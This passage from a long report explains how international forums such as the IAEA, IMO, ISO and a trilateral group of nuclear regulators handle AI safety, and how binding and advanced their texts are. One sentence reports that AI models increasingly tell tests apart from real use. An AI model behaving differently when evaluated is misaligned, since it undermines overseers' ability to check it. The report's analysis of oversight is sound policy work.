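# International forums on AI safety and security in nuclear energy and other sectors: what they discuss and how far they have progressed

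## What these forums are and how to judge their progress

Regulators and governments now meet internationally to discuss how to prevent artificial intelligence (AI) from causing harm in many industries. Some use bodies that date from the 1950s, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the International Maritime Organization (IMO), through which states set shipping rules. Others use networks in which medical device or banking authorities share information, or newer gatherings that deal with AI as a whole. In this report, a forum is any standing body, network or meeting series in which several countries discuss AI.

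The forums publish many documents, and a document's title is a poor guide to its authority. A "framework" may record a commitment by forty governments or the opinion of a dozen experts who met for two days. To judge or advance a forum's progress, a reader needs to know who took part, what kind of AI they had in mind, and what happens to people who ignore the result.

### Who sits in a forum and how it decides

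Each specialised agency of the United Nations covers one field and has states as its members. In the IMO, a typical example, member governments meet in an Assembly, a Council and several committees. They can raise the need for a new treaty or an amendment in any of these bodies, according to *Conventions*, the IMO's guide to its treaties.

The IAEA works in a similar way, although UNSCEB's *The Constitutional Background* records that it has an agreement with the UN but is not a specialised agency in the sense of the UN Charter. All its member states (180 in September 2025) sit in the General Conference with one vote each, and a Board of Governors of 35 states shares the policy-making. According to the IAEA (2025), a Committee of the Whole, in which every member sits, negotiates the wording of resolutions and tries to reach consensus. If it fails, the draft can still go to the plenary for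 a decision. The IAEA adds that in some years the talks have run past midnight on the last day, and the president has moved to "stop the clock" so that the conference does not formally end. Seeking consensus gives every state a reason to hold out over a phrase, which helps to explain why such resolutions are often mildly worded.

The Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), part of the OECD group of mostly rich countries, is a smaller forum. Its governing body, the Steering Committee, meets twice a year (NEA, 2026). The NEA has 34 member countries, one of them suspended, which together hold about 82% of the world's installed nuclear capacity, according to its director-general in *Developing the Workforce of Tomorrow* (Magwood, 2026). China takes part as a partner but is not a member.

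A forum of regulators is looser still. Its members are authorities that approve products or license operators, and their representatives normally have no power to sign treaties. One example is the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), which its *Standard Operating Procedures* (2025) calls a "voluntary group". Under IMDRF's *Terms of Reference* (2024), a management committee of national and regional authorities, including those of Australia, Brazil, Canada, China and the European Union, makes the decisions, approves the scope of each working group and hears quarterly reports in closed session. According to the IMDRF, companies, academics, clinicians and patients can join the working groups, but only officials sit on the committee. What they agree takes effect only when each authority applies it under its own law, which may happen quickly or never.

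Standards bodies have national standards organisations as members, and the largest, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), publishes exact voting rules. According to ISO, a proposal for a new standard first goes to a three-month vote in the relevant committee. It needs a simple majority of the participating members, and at least five of them must actively support it and nominate experts. Those experts write drafts in a working group, where they act as independent specialists rather than national representatives. Once the committee reaches consensus, the draft goes to all ISO members for another three-month vote. It passes if at least two thirds of the committee's participating members favour it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are negative. If the committee has 30 participating members and 60 votes are cast in total, the draft needs 20 votes in favour from the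 committee's participating members, and 16 negative votes would defeat it, even if some came from countries that took no part in writing it. A final two-month vote uses the same thresholds.

Summit series have no permanent membership. A host government invites leaders or ministers, officials negotiate a text beforehand, and each country decides whether to sign it. In *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025) describe the declarations and statements from the AI summits since 2023 as "voluntary outcomes".

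Treaty conferences have stricter formalities. Delegates need credentials, a document in which their state authorises them to take part, and they adopt the text by a formal act such as a vote. The glossary of South Africa's foreign ministry, DIRCO, distinguishes adoption of the text from a state's consent to the treaty. Some bodies, such as the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, do not fit neatly into any of these types.

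### General-purpose AI and single-task AI

An engineer who wants early warning of pump failures can train a model on vibration and temperature readings, including some from pumps that failed soon afterwards. The model outputs one number, the probability that a pump is faulty. The plant can test it on past failures that were not in its training data, count the misses and false alarms, and keep the model fixed from then on. Engineers have long used similar statistical tools, and existing software rules can cover them without much difficulty.

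A large language model, by contrast, is general-purpose AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, defines general-purpose AI as models and systems that can perform a variety of tasks instead of specialising in one function or domain. The report also includes models that predict the structure of many classes of biological molecule, since researchers can adapt them to tasks as different as finding binding sites and designing peptides.

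The experts distinguish the model from the system around it. ChatGPT, for example, is a system in which OpenAI combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat interface, content processing and web access. One company can also build its product on another company's model. A nuclear plant that buys an AI assistant may therefore depend on a model developer it has had no contact with, through a vendor that knows little more about the model than the plant does. Yet the plant's licensee, the company that holds the permit to run it, is still responsible for its safety. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that outsiders generally know little about how developers build, safeguard and evaluate most of the advanced models.

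This makes the pump engineer's method hard to apply to general-purpose models. Nobody can list, let alone test, every task that staff will give one. Performance in tests before release does not reliably predict performance in use, and models now distinguish tests from real use more often than they did before. Developers also keep changing systems after release, so an assistant may behave differently months after a regulator examined it.

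Different sectors also share AI suppliers, because few companies can pay the hundreds of millions of dollars it costs to develop a leading system from scratch. The same model can underlie products in a hospital, a bank and a power station. This creates a risk of what safety engineers call common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several systems at once because they share a component. While a faulty type of pump affects only the plants that use it, a flaw in a widely used language model can appear in several industries on the same day.

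Many texts on "AI" in a particular industry deal only with systems that have a fixed input, a fixed output and a right answer that engineers can check, such as a model that monitors a pump. The title won't show this, so readers need to check the definitions and worked examples. If every example is of this kind, the text offers little help to someone deciding whether control-room staff may consult a chatbot.

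### Safety, security and safeguards

In nuclear energy these are three separate fields, each with its own specialists and rules. The IAEA's *Nuclear Security Series* explains that safety deals with the risks of radiation in normal use and in possible accidents. If a cooling pump seizes and its backup does not start, that is a safety problem. Security deals with intentional malicious acts, such as an insider stealing radioactive material or an intruder using a laptop to tamper with the pump's controls.

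Safeguards are checks through which the IAEA independently verifies that a state does not misuse its nuclear facilities or divert nuclear material from peaceful uses, according to the agency's *Safeguards explained*. For example, an inspector may count the spent fuel assemblies in a pool and compare the number with the state's declaration. States accept these checks by agreement with the IAEA, so safeguards already rest on legal commitments, whatever software the inspectors use.

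A measure that helps safety can harm security, and vice versa, so the IAEA asks states to design the two together. In the textbook example, a locked door slows a saboteur but also slows operators escaping a fire. Similarly, if an AI supplier publishes details of how its model fails, other plants can avoid the fault, but attackers can look for ways to trigger it.

People who work on AI in general use "safety" and "safeguards" differently from nuclear specialists, which causes confusion when the two groups meet. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers cyberattacks and help with biological weapons as well as malfunctions, so its "AI safety" includes much that a nuclear specialist would call security. Its "technical safeguards" are measures such as filters that block harmful outputs, and don't involve inspectors. Two delegations can therefore agree on a sentence about AI safeguards but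 understand it differently.

### When a text binds

The UN's International Law Commission, whose job is to clarify and develop international law, is drafting conclusions on international agreements that are not legally binding. Its drafting committee drafted the first five in May 2026 and presented them to the commission on 5 June. The committee's chair explained that whether a text is binding depends on what the participants intended, which lawyers have to assess case by case. *Non-legally binding international agreements* (Fife, 2026) gives the reasoning behind each draft conclusion.

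A document's title does not settle whether it is legally binding. In a dispute between Somalia and Kenya, the International Court of Justice considered other evidence besides the title "memorandum of understanding". A clause that rules out legal obligations is "normally sufficient" to show what the participants meant, but other provisions can contradict it, and a clause on settling disputes in the same text would raise doubts. The commission's drafts are provisional, and it has left the list of signs that indicate whether a text is binding for a later session.

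The word "declaration" usually suggests that a text is not binding. Negotiators often choose it to signal that they are creating no obligations, as the Samoa Ombudsman's *NHRI Infosheet 22 Key definitions* (2022) points out, although the Universal Declaration of Human Rights later gained binding force as customary law. A voluntary text, such as a technical standard, can also become binding within a country if a parliament writes it into law, a regulator makes it a condition of a licence, or a buyer puts it in a contract.

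Signatures alone do not show how far a treaty has progressed. If a treaty requires ratification, a state that has only signed is not yet bound by it, but must refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat its purpose, according to the IAEA's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*. A state consents to be bound by ratifying, accepting or approving the treaty, and a state that never signed can join by accession if the treaty allows it. The treaty must also enter into force, typically after a fixed number of states have joined. Governments adopted the present version of SOLAS, the main treaty on ship safety, on 1 November 1974, but it did not enter into force until 25 May 1980, according to the IMO's *International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), 1974*.

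Five and a half years is a long time in AI, but amendments can take effect faster. Under older shipping treaties, an amendment usually needed acceptance by two thirds of the parties, and none of the amendments that governments adopted to the 1960 version of SOLAS between 1966 and 1973 got enough. Under the 1974 version, an amendment to most of its technical annexes takes effect after two years, or as little as one if the IMO's safety committee so decides, unless objections come from more than a third of the parties or from parties that own at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. The IMO calls this tacit acceptance. Because AI changes every few months, amending the annex of an existing treaty may well be more useful than writing a new treaty.

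The IMO has no power to enforce its conventions. The state whose flag a ship flies imposes penalties for violations, and officials in a foreign port can hold the ship if its condition plainly does not match its certificates.

### Six steps and four questions

A forum's work on AI can pass through six steps, from a first meeting to rules that somebody applies and checks. Each step produces a document, and each can be confused with something that only resembles it.

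| Step | Document that proves it | Document that people mistake for it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Interest | The forum's own record of a meeting on AI, with a list of those present | An invitation, or the programme of a side event that one country or company organised |
| 2. Mandate | An adopted resolution or approved work programme that gives someone a task | A draft resolution, a proposal for new work, or a speech that calls for action |
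| 3. Shared principles | The final text with the names of those who endorsed it | A chair's summary or an expert report |
| 4. Guidance or technical standards | The final published edition | A draft for comment |
| 5. Binding agreement | The official list of states that have joined, with the date of entry into force | The adopted text, or a list of signatures |
| 6. Application and review | National rules, licence decisions or inspection reports that use the text, and a review of how well it works | An action plan or a survey of intentions |

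Interest is the easiest step to overrate. The IAEA's General Conference has more than 100 side events every year, and member states organise some of them directly, so a panel there shows only that someone arranged it. A mandate assigns a task, as in "requests the secretariat to prepare guidance". A resolution that only "notes with interest" is not a mandate, because it doesn't require anyone to act.

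The third step is harder to apply to expert reports. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated people to the advisory panel of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but the experts had full discretion over the content. The report is therefore good evidence of what specialists think, but no evidence of what any government has accepted. At the fourth step, a publication's rank matters as well as its status, because some bodies, including the IAEA, publish at several levels of authority. The Convention on Nuclear Safety offers a working model for review. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh say it promotes continuous improvement through its peer reviews.

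Forums skip steps and take them out of order. Governments adopted the first SOLAS treaty in 1914, two years after the Titanic sank, without first spending a decade on voluntary principles. A standards committee can publish a specification in a field that has no agreed principles, and a national regulator can enforce a rule years before its international forum takes up the subject. A higher-numbered step is not always better, because a treaty full of generalities may protect people less than a technical standard that every customer demands.

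So the step is only half of the answer, and four questions supply the rest:

1. Does the text cover general-purpose AI? The scope and the definitions usually settle this.
2. Who accepted it? Governments, regulators, a secretariat and individual experts carry very different weight.
3. Whom does it oblige? A treaty binds states. It reaches a licensee or a software company only through national law, a licence or a contract.
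4. What follows if someone ignores it? The answer may be a detained ship, an awkward hour at a review meeting, or nothing.

### An invented example

A hypothetical Dam Regulators' Group has twenty national authorities as members. In March it holds a workshop on AI, and fourteen members send someone. They discuss a vendor's assistant, built on a large language model, that reads inspection logs and drafts orders to open the floodgates. The workshop record, with its attendance list, shows that members are interested in the subject. A trade paper runs the headline "Dam regulators agree AI rules", although the members haven't agreed to anything.

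In October the group's steering committee gives a drafting team a mandate to write principles within a year. Seventeen of the twenty members endorse the result, a four-page Declaration on Trustworthy AI in Dams whose last paragraph rules out any legal obligation. The group now has shared principles. The drafting team then sends out a draft practical guide for comment. The group's website lists the draft under "AI guidance", but the group won't reach the fourth step until the committee approves a final edition. Meanwhile, one member country copies the principles into its licence conditions and sends out inspectors. That country has reached application on its own, without a guide or a treaty, but no one has yet reviewed whether the rules work.

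Asking the four questions shows how limited the declaration is. It defines AI as "a model trained to detect specified conditions from sensor data", which excludes the assistant that started the discussion. Seventeen regulators accepted the text without the involvement of their parliaments. Under the declaration, regulators should take the principles into account, but dam operators are bound only in the country that changed its licences, where they can lose their licence for ignoring the principles. In the other sixteen countries, ignoring them has no consequences.

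It seems fair to say that seventeen countries have principles for single-task AI, one has applied them, and none has shown more than interest in general-purpose AI. The easiest next move is probably for a member worried about the assistant to ask for a wider definition in the draft guide before the comment deadline. The committee may reply that this goes beyond the drafting team's mandate. The member would then have to return to step two and get a new decision from the committee.

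## Getting AI onto the agenda of the nuclear agencies

The IAEA's work on AI shows how a subject can move from interest to mandate and then stall. In 2021 the agency held a technical meeting on AI, which led to a book on AI for nuclear applications, science and technology. A technical meeting lets specialists compare their work, but it doesn't give the agency's staff, the Secretariat, instructions from member states. Those come mainly through the resolutions the General Conference adopts each September.

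### What the resolutions ask for

An IAEA resolution has two parts. The preamble gives the background in lettered clauses that open with words such as "recalling" or "noting". The operative part calls for action in numbered paragraphs that open with verbs such as "requests" or "encourages".

A topic gains a lot by moving from a resolution's preamble to its operative paragraphs, because the director general has to account for the latter. His July 2025 report, the IAEA's *Nuclear and Radiation Safety* (2025), uses footnotes to link the Secretariat's activities to numbered paragraphs of the previous year's resolution. A topic that appears only in the preamble has no such number, so nobody has to report on it.

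AI was in the operative part of a resolution by September 2023, when IAEA members adopted *Nuclear Security* (2023). A year later, it was in the operative parts of both IAEA's *Nuclear and radiation safety* (2024) and its *Nuclear Security* (2024).

| Resolution | Preamble | Task for the Secretariat in the operative part |
|---|---|---|
| Security, 29 September 2023 | "noting the potential areas for application and challenges of artificial intelligence" | Keep identifying benefits and challenges, explore whether it could offer technical assistance, and inform members of progress |
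| Safety, 20 September 2024 | "recognizing potential benefits and challenges of emerging and innovative technologies, inter alia artificial intelligence" | Keep identifying benefits and challenges, provide technical assistance on request, and inform members of progress |
| Security, 20 September 2024 | "noting the potential benefits and challenges of artificial intelligence" | The same as in 2023, word for word |

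All three operative paragraphs begin with "requests", so they are mandates, though modest ones. The Secretariat must "continue identifying" benefits and challenges, which suggests that it was already doing so. None of the paragraphs includes a deadline or a request for a guide on AI. In the preceding paragraph of both years' security resolutions, members encourage the Secretariat to follow innovations "with a view to developing guidance". That could cover AI, but "encourages" is weaker than "requests", and the paragraph doesn't name any technology.

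IAEA members adopted the two 2024 resolutions at the same plenary meeting, but gave the Secretariat more to do on safety than on security. A regulator that wants help assessing an AI system for pump monitoring can cite paragraph 5 of the safety resolution in its request. There is less to cite for a regulator worried that an intruder could fool an AI camera system, because under the security resolution the Secretariat need only "explore the possibility" of assistance. States are probably more guarded about security because outside help may mean showing foreigners how they protect their material. In the security resolution, they stress confidentiality and assert that responsibility for nuclear security rests "entirely" with each state.

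Members also narrowed the task by asking about the benefits and challenges of AI "in support of nuclear security", which most naturally means AI that a plant or a regulator uses for protection. The challenges would then include a detection system that misses intruders, but less clearly an attacker who uses AI to find weaknesses in a plant's computers. The Secretariat could study such attacks under the paragraph on computer security, but there members only note the importance of computer security and the need for states to take their own measures. In 2024 they added a clause to the preamble recognising that cyberattacks may compromise nuclear security.

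None of the AI paragraphs defines AI. This has the advantage of allowing work on large language models, which a definition limited to sensor data would exclude. But it also lets the Secretariat fulfil the request by working only on single-task systems, and a member that cares about general-purpose AI can't point to any wording that requires work on it.

AI is also a very small part of these texts. The request about AI is one of at least 146 operative paragraphs in the 2024 safety resolution.

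Comparing resolutions from one year to the next can reveal changes that no press release mentions. In the 2023 IAEA resolution, members welcomed the coming revision of the top-level publications in the Nuclear Security Series, the agency's security guidance. They asked the Secretariat to help make the publications' terminology consistent and "to take into account new and emerging threats, while ensuring stability". The corresponding paragraph in 2024 kept the request about terminology but dropped the reference to threats. The resolution gives no reason for the change, and members can still raise AI in the revision, but the 2024 text no longer includes a reference to emerging threats that a delegate could quote in support of covering AI.

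### What the Secretariat did with the request

The director general's report covers July 2024 to June 2025 and lists five pieces of work under the AI paragraph of the safety resolution:

- The Secretariat continued drafting a technical document on the safety and security implications of using AI in nuclear installations.
- It held a technical meeting on advanced technologies at research reactors, including AI, robotics and digital control systems, in September and October 2024.
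- It developed training tools and technical documents on emergency response, intended partly to help members see what AI could and could not do there.
- It held a consultancy meeting in February 2025 on AI in the radiation protection of patients, along with a series of seven webinars. One in April 2025 gave an overview, and one in June covered the technology.
- It held a technical meeting in June 2025 on public communication in emergencies, where participants exchanged information on countering disinformation, including the kind that AI produces.

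The list covers very different problems. A webinar on patients' radiation doses may be useful to hospitals, but it won't help a regulator decide whether to allow an AI assistant in a control room. The meeting on disinformation dealt with AI used by outsiders, who don't need a licence from a nuclear regulator. Only the technical document covers power plants, research reactors and fuel cycle facilities together, and in mid-2025 it was still a draft with a provisional title. The IAEA gives dates and places for the meetings but no attendance figures for any of the AI work, so the report shows that the Secretariat was active but not how many countries took part.

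Members adopted the safety resolution on 20 September 2024, and the meeting on research reactors began before the end of that month. An international technical meeting takes more than ten days to organise, so the Secretariat must have planned it earlier and then reported it under the new paragraph. The resolution therefore gave backing to work that staff had already started, which is useful if a member later asks on whose authority they are doing it. The timing makes the meeting weaker evidence that the members' request caused the work.

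On the security side, IAEA (2025) reported the approval of a new coordinated research project, in which institutes from several countries work on one problem. As its title, "Enhancing Computer Security of Artificial Intelligence Applications for Nuclear Technologies", indicates, the project is about protecting the AI system itself. This addresses a gap, because someone who tampers with a plant's AI model may not need to touch the plant's other controls. In safeguards, the agency held a workshop in January 2025 on AI for nuclear verification. The IAEA's own inspectors are the users in this area, so the agency can adopt a tool without first persuading 180 states to regulate it, though it still has to convince them that the results are sound.

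The agency has also issued guidelines for using generative AI, which produces text or images. They are the clearest sign that general-purpose AI has entered the agency's work, but they fall far short of criteria for licensing such tools in a plant.

### The symposium of December 2025

The best-known IAEA event on AI so far is a symposium on 3 and 4 December 2025. Global Issues' *IAEA chief urges countries to recommit to nuclear non-proliferation* (2025) announced it as the first symposium on how nuclear energy and AI can benefit each other, with nuclear energy powering AI infrastructure and AI improving nuclear technology.

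The first half of that subject has little to do with keeping AI safe. A power company can sell electricity to a data centre without using AI in its own plant. Such sales raise questions about finance, construction, grid connections and the safety of new reactors, which would be much the same for any other large customer. The second half is relevant, but "improve" could equally mean cheaper maintenance, faster design or fewer accidents. The announcement doesn't mention the risks of AI.

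Electricity supply attracts ministers, and it stayed on the agenda. When Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, opened the General Conference in September 2026, he raised nuclear power for AI data centres and cited estimates that nuclear capacity could more than triple by 2060, according to WAM's *World is moving with great optimism towards peaceful uses of nuclear energy* (2026). A headline such as "IAEA chief discusses AI" may therefore be about selling reactors. A reader can judge how much an event contributed to AI safety by counting the hours in the programme that remain after excluding sessions where AI appears only as a user of electricity, and by checking whether the remaining sessions dealt with a model's failures or only with its uses.

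A symposium may still be worth holding, because regulators can meet vendors there and a delegate can go home with an idea for the next resolution. But if no member state then proposes wording for that resolution, the subject is no closer to the agenda than it was before the symposium. The second step most often fails this way, and the failure is easy to miss because the event itself went well.

### The nuclear security conference of 2024

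The IAEA holds an International Conference on Nuclear Security (ICONS) about every four years. The 2013, 2016 and 2020 conferences each produced a ministerial declaration, but the 2024 conference, titled "Shaping the Future", ended without an agreed text. Its co-presidents instead issued a statement "under their own responsibility", as members recorded in the IAEA security resolution that September.

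That makes it a chair's summary rather than a set of shared principles, although the co-presidents considered members' views. Members called the expert discussions valuable.

The lack of a declaration matters because the Secretariat uses such texts when it prepares the four-year Nuclear Security Plan for its security work. According to the 2023 IAEA resolution, the Secretariat and members considered the 2020 ministerial declaration when they developed the plan for 2022–2025. Members again asked for the conferences and their declarations to be considered in the plan for 2026–2029, but the latest declaration was still the one from 2020, which ministers had agreed more than two years before ChatGPT came out. If the next conference also comes after four years, ministers will have their next chance to agree on anything about AI and nuclear security in this forum in 2028.

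Despite that failure, the General Conference adopted its security resolution later in 2024 with the request on AI intact. States that cannot agree on a political declaration can sometimes agree on a technical paragraph, especially one repeated from the previous year.

### No agreement in September 2026

At the General Conference of 14 to 18 September 2026, members failed to agree on any of the five resolutions they traditionally pass on the agency's main work, according to a statement by Russia's mission in Vienna reported in RIA Novosti's *Генконференция МАГАТЭ в этом году не приняла ни одной из пяти резолюций* (2026). The five cover peaceful uses of nuclear energy, safeguards, safety, security and technical cooperation, including both resolutions that had carried the requests on AI. On this account, there is no new text on AI from September 2026.

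The mission added that the session was about 20 hours shorter than the 2025 session, when delegates left in the early hours of Saturday. Negotiators seem to have decided early that negotiating for another night would not help.

The conference could still pass resolutions by majority. Sada El-Balad's *انتصار دبلوماسي .. «الطاقة الذرية» تعتمد القرار المصري بشأن ضمانات المنشآت النووية* (2026) reports that the conference adopted Egypt's yearly resolution on safeguards in the Middle East by 112 votes to none. In Vestnik Kavkaza's *Ulyanov sees alarming trends of crisis nature within IAEA*, Mikhail Ulyanov, Russia's representative, complained that the conference keeps adopting political resolutions on North Korea, Ukraine and the Middle East without consensus but cannot produce texts on its core work.

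Ulyanov speaks for a party to these disputes, and other delegations may well blame Russia. He also counts 2025 as a year of breakdown, but IAEA (2025) lists a resolution on nuclear and radiation safety for that year. Both can be true if the plenary passed the resolution without consensus. Anyone who wants to rely on the mandate for AI should start with the 2025 text, compare its paragraph on AI with the 2024 one, and find out how members adopted it.

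It is unclear whether an old request still applies when no new one follows. Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA wraps annual conference with key nuclear resolutions* explains that resolutions guide the agency's policy for the following year, which suggests that they lose force after that. But the AI paragraphs of 2023 and 2024 have no end date, and the Secretariat can reasonably continue the drafts and research projects it has already begun. New work is more likely to suffer. Staff who want to start a guide on language models in control rooms, for example, would have to justify it with a sentence that members wrote at least a year earlier.

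AI does not appear to have caused the breakdown. The disputes that the press reported in 2025 were about the war in Ukraine and attacks on nuclear facilities in Iran. Nuclear Engineering International reported that a draft resolution by Iran, Russia and China was withdrawn that year under pressure from the United States. A paragraph on AI that no country opposes can still be lost if countries object to other parts of a long resolution.

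There is also some disagreement about AI. On 8 September 2026, six days before the conference opened, Iran's delegation told the Board of Governors that member states had not yet fully examined or understood the technical, legal and operational implications of AI in nuclear security. The delegation asked the Secretariat to consult members closely and insisted that states take a meaningful part in decisions on guidance (Iran's mission in Vienna, *Iran Statement at IAEA BoG*, 2026).

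There are good reasons for this. Most members have no company that develops leading AI models, and they have reason to fear guidance written around the products and habits of the few members that do. Members also base the terms of their security resolutions on guidance agreed by consensus, so a text that half of them did not expect would have little authority. But these reasons set no deadline, so a state can always say that it needs more time to understand a changing technology while plants keep buying it.

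In the same statement, the delegation criticised the Board for failing to condemn attacks on Iran's nuclear facilities and alleged that leaks of confidential information had helped saboteurs. Fear of leaks could directly affect AI work, because the Secretariat needs operators and states to report how AI systems fail in nuclear plants, and a state that believes its reports will reach an enemy will send as little as possible.

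### Money and the next request

A mandate can also fail for lack of money. The AI paragraphs specify no funding and create no new unit, and the General Conference decides on the agency's regular budget in separate resolutions. On security, members acknowledged in 2024 that the agency needs money, including through its Nuclear Security Fund. But the operative paragraph only calls on states "to consider providing" support, "as appropriate", so a government can vote for the AI request without contributing anything to it.

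The IAEA supports work on small modular reactors, which are compact reactors that companies plan to build largely in factories, more fully than work on AI. It has an agency-wide platform for these reactors that brings several departments together, and it names the platform in its programme and budget for 2026–2027. Members noted the platform in the 2024 safety resolution, and a large conference on these reactors followed in October of that year. In the same resolution, members asked for the benefits and challenges of AI to be identified, but did not provide for a comparable platform. AI work may still have money, since staff can pay for meetings from existing programmes, but it has to compete with everything else in those programmes.

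A member state that wants to move the subject forward could propose a more specific paragraph, such as one asking the Secretariat to prepare guidance on general-purpose AI models in nuclear installations, report on the draft within two years, and estimate the cost. These details would make the request harder to fulfil with a few webinars, but each would also give some delegation a new reason to block consensus. A sensible compromise would be to seek a small change first, such as replacing "explore the possibility of providing" with "provide" in the security resolution, because members have already accepted "provide" for safety.

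The Convention on Nuclear Safety offers another route. Its parties hold their own review meetings, where groups of countries discuss national reports. The parties then identify major common issues and agree on actions to address them, as members recalled in the 2024 IAEA safety resolution. A country could describe in its report how it regulates AI, or name AI as a challenge, and ask others to do the same. If several did, AI could become a common issue without a new General Conference resolution. Confirmation would have to come from the agreed record of the review meeting, because a mention in one country's report shows only that country's interest.

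Regulators can also work together without any of these bodies. Three regulators have published a joint paper on AI in nuclear applications without needing the agreement of 180 states.

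## Nuclear regulators agree principles and test them on cases

In March 2022 the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began to work together informally on new technologies. They found a shared interest in AI, according to CNSC's *Trilateral Principles Paper on the Deployment of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Activities*. *Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence* (Churchill, 2024) dates their AI working group to November 2022. The group consisted of a policy officer from Canada, an inspector from Britain and a data scientist from the United States. On 5 September 2024 the three agencies released the resulting paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*.

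The three regulators took 22 months to agree on the 24-page paper, the last six pages of which are a reading list and a table of standards. The paper commits them to little. They state in a disclaimer at the front that it is neither a set of requirements nor guidance, and that any future guidance or rule on AI will go through each agency's usual process. If one regulator accepts an AI system, the others need not accept a similar one, so a company that has persuaded the Canadian regulator to allow its pump monitor, for example, may have to make its case again in Britain. The regulators promise to harmonise their approaches only "to the extent practicable".

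The paper is therefore a set of principles shared by three regulators, CNSC, ONR and NRC, and a licensee that ignores it breaks no rule. It defines AI as technologies that learn from data or experience to do tasks that would otherwise need human intelligence, and names generative language models among the examples, so its definition covers general-purpose AI. But most of the cases it works through are single-task systems, such as a camera that detects fire or a model that inspects welds. The paper discusses attackers who tamper with the AI itself, but not attackers who use AI to break into a nuclear facility's computers.

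### Four regions

The regulators sort AI systems into four regions of a chart, based on how much harm a failure could do and how much the AI does without people.

| | AI informs people, who decide | AI acts, with a supervisor or with nobody |
|---|---|---|
| **Failure could seriously affect safety or security** | Region three: for example, software that helps to design or maintain safety systems | Region four: for example, AI that optimises reactor control or protection |
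| **Failure has little or no direct effect** | Region one: the most freedom to deploy | Region two: the plant has to maintain the AI and control changes to it |

An autonomous system, in the sense used here, responds to situations that nobody programmed it to handle. A reactor protection system that shuts the reactor down when pressure passes a fixed limit is automatic but not autonomous, because engineers wrote its rule in advance. A plant can therefore have many automatic safety systems and nothing on the right-hand side of the chart.

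Regions three and four differ in whether a person has time to check the AI's output before anyone acts on it. In region three there is time, but a missed error could still be serious, so the check has to be thorough. In region four a person might be able to check the output in principle, but not soon enough, so either the AI has to work properly or a more robust system has to limit the damage when it doesn't.

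CNSC, ONR and NRC put no numbers on either axis of the chart and do not say how to quantify the risk. A licensee can use the chart to see how much scrutiny to expect, but a vendor and a regulator can still disagree about where a system belongs, most likely over the boundary between "minimal" and "significant" harm.

### The turbine example

To illustrate the problem, the regulators describe an AI system that analyses a plant's turbine maintenance data and works out which maintenance jobs the plant can cut. The turbine turns steam into electricity and is not itself a reactor safety system. If the software only makes suggestions to an engineer, most people would put it in region one.

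But if the plant skips a job that mattered, the turbine may trip (shut itself down) more often without good reason. This can cause reactor trips, each of which places a demand on the reactor's safety systems. Suppose, for illustration, that the turbine causes one reactor trip every two years and the protection system fails once in 10,000 demands. The plant can expect one failure every 20,000 years. If the maintenance cuts raise the rate to two trips a year, it can expect one every 5,000 years, even though the protection system is unchanged.

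So the software has moved up the chart, from region one towards region three. If the plant then lets it cancel jobs without an engineer's approval, it also moves right, towards region four. The plant can easily undo the move to the right, because maintenance planning usually leaves days or weeks for a review. The upward move is harder to undo, because the reviewer has to ask how many reactor trips a cancelled job might add, and someone who looks only at the turbine will not think to ask that.

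Plants that buy the same software may all eliminate the same job. CNSC, ONR and NRC warn of common-cause failure in AI systems that licensees install at more than one reactor site. They do not discuss failures that also affect other industries through a shared language model. No nuclear regulator could detect such a failure from its own plants.

### Advice on design and use

The regulators' most basic advice is to use the simplest technology that does the job, because engineers can analyse how a simple device fails. Sometimes this means not using AI. A licensee that does use AI can add a simple conventional system alongside it to stop unknown failures from causing harm.

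The regulators apply this to an AI system that helps control-room operators make decisions. No standard covers such a system, but standards exist for control rooms, for safety software and for ranking equipment by its importance to safety. The regulators would expect the licensee to pick the relevant ones, identify the gaps that arise because the system uses AI, and propose measures for the remaining risk. This is sensible, but it leaves the hardest part of the work to the licensee, and two licensees could identify quite different gaps.

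The advice can favor AI. Workers handle some radioactive materials in a glove box, a sealed container with built-in gloves. An AI-controlled machine could do the work instead, and the risk of it damaging the container may be negligible compared with the radiation dose workers avoid.

CNSC, ONR and NRC see a risk that operators will trust AI too little or too much. Operators trust their gauges because gauges are predictable and can be compared with one another, but they cannot see how most modern AI systems arrive at an answer. They may therefore second-guess the system so often that it is useless, or trust it so completely that they stop checking it and no longer serve as a backup. The regulators suggest that designers display the AI's uncertainty, add alarms for doubtful performance, and decide in advance how control passes from the AI to a person and back. They also want staff to keep a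 minimum level of qualification in jobs that AI assists, since an operator who has lost the skill cannot take over.

System boundaries limit what goes into the AI and what comes out. For example, an AI system might propose a flow rate for cooling water, and a conventional device would pass on only values within a range that engineers have already shown to be safe. The plant can then rely on the device, whatever the AI proposes. This works well for numbers, but it is much harder to see how it would work for a language model that gives written advice, because nobody can define a safe range for written advice.

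Boundaries on what the AI can do also reduce the monitoring a plant needs, which includes tracking accuracy and error rates and looking for signs of tampering. The regulators prefer small modules with one function each, because engineers can trace a fault to a module more easily than they can diagnose a large model. General-purpose AI does not fit this preference well.

A module that works well in one place can fail in another. For example, a camera system trained to detect fire in an auxiliary building may fail in a room full of safety equipment because the surroundings differ from those in its training data. Conditions can also change where the system is already installed. Data drift means that the plant's current data no longer resemble the training data. Model drift means that the model no longer fits the process it describes. Retraining can correct both, but it can also overfit the model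 to the new examples or introduce a bias. The plant then has to test the model again, because earlier results apply to the previous version.

### Why nobody can state the failure probability

In the paper, CNSC, ONR and NRC state that "no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component" within a system. This matters in nuclear safety because engineers often describe a safety device by the probability that it fails when it is needed.

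Under the usual statistical method, if a device passes *n* tests without failure, an engineer can be 95% confident that its failure probability is below about 3/*n*. Showing a probability below one in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 tests without failure. The calculation holds only if the tests are a fair sample of the situations the device will meet, the device stays the same, and someone can tell a right answer from a wrong one.

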